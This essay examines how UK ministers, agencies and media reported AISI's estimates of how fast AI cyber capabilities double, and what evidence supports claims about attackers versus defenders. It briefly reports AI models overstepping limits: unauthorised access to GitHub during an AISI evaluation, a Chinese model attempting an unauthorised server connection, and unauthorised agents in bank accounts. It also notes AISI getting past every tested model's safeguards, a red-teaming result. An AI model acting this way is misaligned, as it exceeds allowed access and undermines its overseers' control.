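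Two other details are less accurate. According to the press release, an expert-level task requires up to 10 years of experience, but AISI defines it as requiring at least 10. The government also claimed that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach, but AISI had published no supporting comparison with people working without a model. In the trial that Hong and colleagues published two months later, more than half of the participants without AI grew human cells.

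The UK government reported a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in safeguards before it mentioned hacking. It added that AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but didn't explain that the 40-fold figure compares only two models and concerns biological misuse.

Computer Weekly repeated the press release's sentence on future investment in evaluation nearly word for word. The trade body techUK wrote its own summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which included the finding that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. AISI had left that finding out of its executive summary. techUK also listed the findings on safeguards, so its readers got a more balanced picture than people who read only AISI's headlines.

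### The ministers' letter

Four months later, the technology secretary and the security minister used the trend to urge businesses to prepare for a rapid increase in AI capabilities over the next year. In *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that AISI assessed frontier model capabilities to be "doubling every four months", compared with every eight months previously. They called the trajectory "clear" and included none of AISI's caveats.

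AISI estimated in February that the doubling time was 4.7 months, but did not publish the estimate until May. The ministers may have rounded it down to four, or they may have had an unpublished estimate that included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced the week before. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means about sixfold growth.

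The wording had also become broader. AISI had estimated how quickly the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles, but a business leader could take "frontier model capabilities" to mean that AI becomes twice as good at everything every four months. The comparison with eight months also obscured the different periods that the two estimates cover.

The advice in the letter doesn't depend on any of this. Kendall and Jarvis asked businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme and sign up for free warnings of possible attacks. They acknowledged that organisations should take the same steps against traditional threats, and that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software. The doubling time only adds a reason to take these steps sooner.

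The ministers wrote that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification are significantly less likely to suffer a damaging incident, but they gave no figure. A figure would be a useful measure of defence and would help a business more than the doubling time, although careful companies may be both more likely to get certified and less likely to suffer an attack.

Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), was less alarmed that month. Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* reported that he didn't yet consider AI a national security threat, because the new models were "not finding new attacks" but exposing more weaknesses in technology that organisations had failed to update. He still wanted organisations to improve their defences with "10 times urgency", so he and the ministers gave similar advice even though they judged the same model differently.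 His argument is weaker now, since AISI reported in December that OpenAI's newest models had carried out original security research on its Zero Energy network.

### A figure that outlived its revision

In late June 2026, the Turkish news agency Anadolu covered an AI misuse report by Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The article cited AISI for a doubling time of roughly eight months, although AISI had published its shorter estimate in May. It used the figure as background, without caveats or an accompanying measure of defence.

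Other publications were giving different numbers by then. *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, by the trade body techUK, attributed the ministers' four-month figure to AISI's "latest report". Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, also from June, gave about five months. In December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* correctly gave the old estimate followed by the new one.

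| Date | Source | Doubling time | What doubles, as described there | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | UK government | About 8 months | Duration of some cyber tasks | 2.8 times |
| April 2026 | Kendall and Jarvis | 4 months | Frontier model capabilities | 8 times |
| May 2026 | AISI | 4.7 months | Length of cyber tasks, at 80% success | 5.9 times |
| June 2026 | Expert Insights | About 5 months | Time horizon for reliable autonomous cyber operations | 5.3 times |
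| June 2026 | Anadolu | About 8 months | Some cyber capabilities | 2.8 times |
| December 2026 | ITPro | 8 months, then under 5 | Length of cyber tasks | 2.8 times, then over 5.3 |

A reader of both June articles could have concluded that experts disagreed about the pace of progress, but both numbers came from AISI. The eight-month figure remains a reasonable average for early 2023 to mid-2025, and became misleading only when writers presented it as the current pace.

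The old figure probably stayed in use because it was easier to find. AISI put it in the executive summary of its best-known publication, then published the revision in a separate post without issuing a second edition. The old figure makes AI progress look slower than AISI now estimates, so a wish to alarm readers doesn't explain its continued use.

Expert Insights placed the trend next to a claim by Chichester, an NCSC director, that the government was using frontier models to find weaknesses that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. This is a real benefit for defence, but an official's impression of time saved isn't comparable with a trend AISI measured across many models.

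### The NCSC's response to Zero Energy

The NCSC used AISI's work more carefully than the ministers had. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, responded to the Zero Energy results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" and advised them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

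According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh also wrote that nobody should read the test results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. He added that the results didn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

These positions are compatible, because organisations don't need proof that AI can defeat every network before they review an assessment that assumes it can't complete an attack. AISI's tests supported that assumption in December 2025, but by April 2026 it was wrong for undefended networks.

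Help Net Security reports that Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. He based this on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters, which AISI's tests don't measure. He didn't estimate what share of networks the models could break into.

AISI's work suggested that open-weight models lag four to six months behind the frontier. Haigh also used this trend to forecast that models with cyber skills comparable to the Astra models would probably be openly available during 2027.

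OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a lag of four to six months would put an open equivalent between January and March 2027. Even a 15-month lag would put it in December 2027, so the forecast doesn't depend on the exact estimate. The bigger uncertainty is whether open models will match the latest jumps as quickly as they matched earlier ones, which AISI had said its estimate didn't predict.

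Haigh gave no measure of defence to compare with these results, but did set a target, saying that organisations should deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". US senators wrote in November that testing and installing fixes across connected systems can take weeks or months. If the senators are right, many organisations are far from meeting the NCSC's target, and that delay matters more to them than whether open models catch up in four months or six.

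Like the ministers, Haigh acknowledged that his advice wasn't new. He argued that the necessary tools and standards already existed, and that only the urgency of using them was new.

### The Prime Minister's warning

Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" with AI. ITPro reports that he based his comments on AISI's research into how fast the length of cyber tasks AI can complete is doubling. But his main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, and a trend in hacking skills is only indirect evidence about that.

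The Straits Times gives a more direct source, a letter in which AISI's directors wrote that this prospect had come much closer because AI companies were using AI to build their next models. ITPro may therefore have made the link with the cyber trend itself. Burnham used the letter to argue for an international agreement through the G20. He kept its most important caveat, quoting the directors as believing, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

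Burnham also said that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

AISI's trend can't explain such a rise. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the tasks models can complete would have grown only about 1.7-fold between the middle of those six months and the middle of November. Criminals may have started using AI in large numbers at about the same time, or victims may have become better at recognising it and more willing to report it. Either way, the trend in test results is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

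A count of reported attacks also doesn't show how well defenders did. If attackers made six times as many attempts and defenders stopped the same share, the harm would rise sixfold even though neither side had improved relative to the other. Burnham gave no figure for the share of attempts that failed.

### Official warnings without the trends

Some of the strongest official warnings don't cite AISI or the International AI Safety Report. On 22 June 2026, the leaders of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months."

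AISI had written in May that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling in "months, not years". The agencies' similar wording may be a coincidence, and they cited no test, study or figure. AISI's results may have influenced the statement, because the NCSC signed it and works closely with AISI, but readers can't check the evidence behind the agencies' judgement.

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote that AI would improve defence "over time", but described faster and more sophisticated attacks in the present tense, which suggests they expected attackers to benefit first. They also claimed, without giving figures, that organisations using AI for security could detect weaknesses earlier and reduce the cost of incidents.

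In November a group of US senators went further and stated that defences "are not keeping pace". In their letter to the Director of National Intelligence, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, they based this on four recent developments:

- AI had found serious flaws in PHP, software that millions of websites use, and some governments and companies had shut down their sites to repair them.
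- Banks had found unauthorised AI agents accessing customers' accounts, and sometimes couldn't tell whether the customer had sent them.
- A series of cyberattacks in Japan had led to large data breaches.
- In a security test, a Chinese AI model had attempted an unauthorised connection to a server in China.

Of these problems, only the attacks in Japan clearly show attackers succeeding. The discovery of the PHP flaws could even help defenders if AI found them before criminals did. The senators' best argument is that AI helps attackers exploit flaws faster than many organisations can install fixes. This is the right comparison, and it doesn't depend on AISI's trends, but the senators gave no figures to show that the gap is growing.

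The NCSC publishes some counts of real incidents. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026. It gave support in 337 cases, of which 80 were nationally significant. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with one of four familiar methods, such as phishing or misuse of a valid account.

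None of those routes requires frontier AI, though AI can make each of them easier to use. For 2028, the NCSC similarly expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in outdated technology on a large scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The NCSC says in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) that its assessments combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the evidence for the forecast.

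Ministers have sometimes quoted figures on defence too. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a government initiative had fixed more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems (Tech.eu, *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety*, 2026). The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were, how many remain and how long the repairs took.

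### Whether analysts' arguments need the trends

Analysts were already comparing attack with defence before AISI published its trends. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (April 2025) collects nine arguments that AI favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, though the equal count doesn't mean the two cases are equally strong. The paper also suggests that AI may affect cyber conflict early because the work is digital and AI developers can get quick feedback on it. AISI's later results are consistent with this suggestion, but they don't show which side will gain more.

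In an article on AI agents in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, the writers rely on rising test scores to argue that AI is approaching the point where it could run sustained campaigns instead of isolated attacks. Their example of such a campaign is the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside government networks. They cite results from the security firm Irregular's expert-level challenges, which almost no frontier model could solve until mid-2025. By late autumn, models were solving 60% of them.

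The argument would be much weaker without evidence that models are improving, but that evidence doesn't have to come from AISI. AISI's results on its own expert-level tasks show a similar rise, which offers some independent support. The argument is weakest when it moves from solving challenges to running a campaign. The intruders of 2015 had to stay unnoticed for months, and neither Irregular's success rates nor AISI's simulated networks show whether a model could do that.

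A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues instead that if attackers and defenders can use comparable tools to find flaws, the advantage will move to areas where people can still do something AI can't. Its examples are niche skills, insider threats and cyber-physical operations (attacks on equipment such as industrial machinery).

This reasoning holds at any doubling time, as long as both sides have similar tools. But AISI's results cast doubt on one of the examples, because Claude Mythos Preview has completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems. The simulated network had no active defenders, so people may still have an advantage in real operations, though it could be temporary. It is also doubtful that both sides have similar tools while only some organisations have access to the best models.

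Another Just Security article on that inequality argues that AI gives defenders a reasonable chance only if organisations adopt it widely, because criminals target small businesses, local hospitals and schools that can't afford the best protection. Security companies claim to have cut the time it takes to investigate an incident from hours to minutes, but this helps only their customers.

The speed of AI progress makes this problem more urgent but doesn't create it. A small hospital without AI tools would be vulnerable whether attackers' capabilities doubled every four months or every eight. The best evidence for or against the argument would be the share of such organisations that use AI for defence, which neither AISI nor the International AI Safety Report tracks.

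The think tank BISI also cites a biology result from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on virology problems. BISI adds that people without specialist knowledge can access such abilities by typing ordinary questions. It predicts that the gap between AI capabilities and safeguards will very probably remain central to policy debates throughout 2026.

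The prediction is safe, since people can debate a gap whether or not it is growing. The claim about access needs qualifying, because although novices can get access to the model, those with mid-2025 models in the trial by Hong and colleagues were no more likely than those without them to complete all the core laboratory tasks. BISI's evidence on safeguards, such as the growing number of company safety frameworks, doesn't measure how fast protection is improving.

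All five of these analyses would reach the same conclusions without AISI's doubling time. Five works are too few to show what the whole field does, but such arguments don't need the figure because the balance between attackers and defenders depends on who gets new skills first, how well they use them and how quickly vulnerable organisations repair their systems.

### Criticisms and replies

The most common criticism, which officials themselves make, is that laboratory tasks differ from real attacks. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre cautioned that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. In *Securing the age of AI*, a BCS interview, a representative of the intelligence agency GCHQ acknowledged "clear scientific limitations" in current methods for judging the safety of advanced models. The representative also thought that AI lets attackers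 move faster, "not necessarily smarter".

AISI replies that its tests may understate what models can do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI describing the Zero Energy results as a "conservative estimate" of the two models' capabilities. This answers only part of the criticism, because the test had no security team that might have stopped the models.

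Another objection is that nobody outside AISI can check results for unnamed models. This applies fully to the Trends Report, and so to the figures that ministers, journalists and trade bodies repeated from it. AISI has partly answered the objection by naming the models in its later evaluations, so outsiders can compare its findings with those of other testers such as Irregular.

AISI's dependence on developers for access is harder to fix. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that in October 2026 AISI had "once again" received access to major US models before their release. Tech.eu reports that this round of testing followed work with AI developers and the US government. Narayan pointed out that other countries develop much of the technology Britain depends on.

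This arrangement could distort a trend without anyone falsifying a result. If one company delayed access to its best model by three months, AISI's published results would show the frontier advancing later than it did.

In AISI's defence, few other organisations have comparable access, and without AISI the public would have to rely even more on developers' own tests. AISI has also published results that developers would probably not welcome, including its success in getting past their safeguards. But it didn't name the companies in the Trends Report, so the finding did little damage to any one of them. The UK government says in its factsheet that AISI's findings help companies strengthen safeguards and decide how to release models. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, though it may be weaker when they expect an embarrassing result.

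Critics of the government's October plans wanted firmer obligations. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told ITPro that the plans created no new regulatory power and placed no duty on AI developers. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, argued in a later ITPro article that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. A legal right to test models would make AISI's series less dependent on goodwill, but it might be difficult to enforce against an American company that hadn't yet released its model in Britain.

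AISI's tests have also caused harm outside the laboratory. On 4 August 2026 it disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had gained unauthorised access to the software platform GitHub during an evaluation. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called AISI "a good group" and said it had drawn good lessons from the incident. He was praising AISI's response to a mistake, which is narrower than the headline suggests. His praise is a reason to trust AISI's openness, but it doesn't confirm its measurements.
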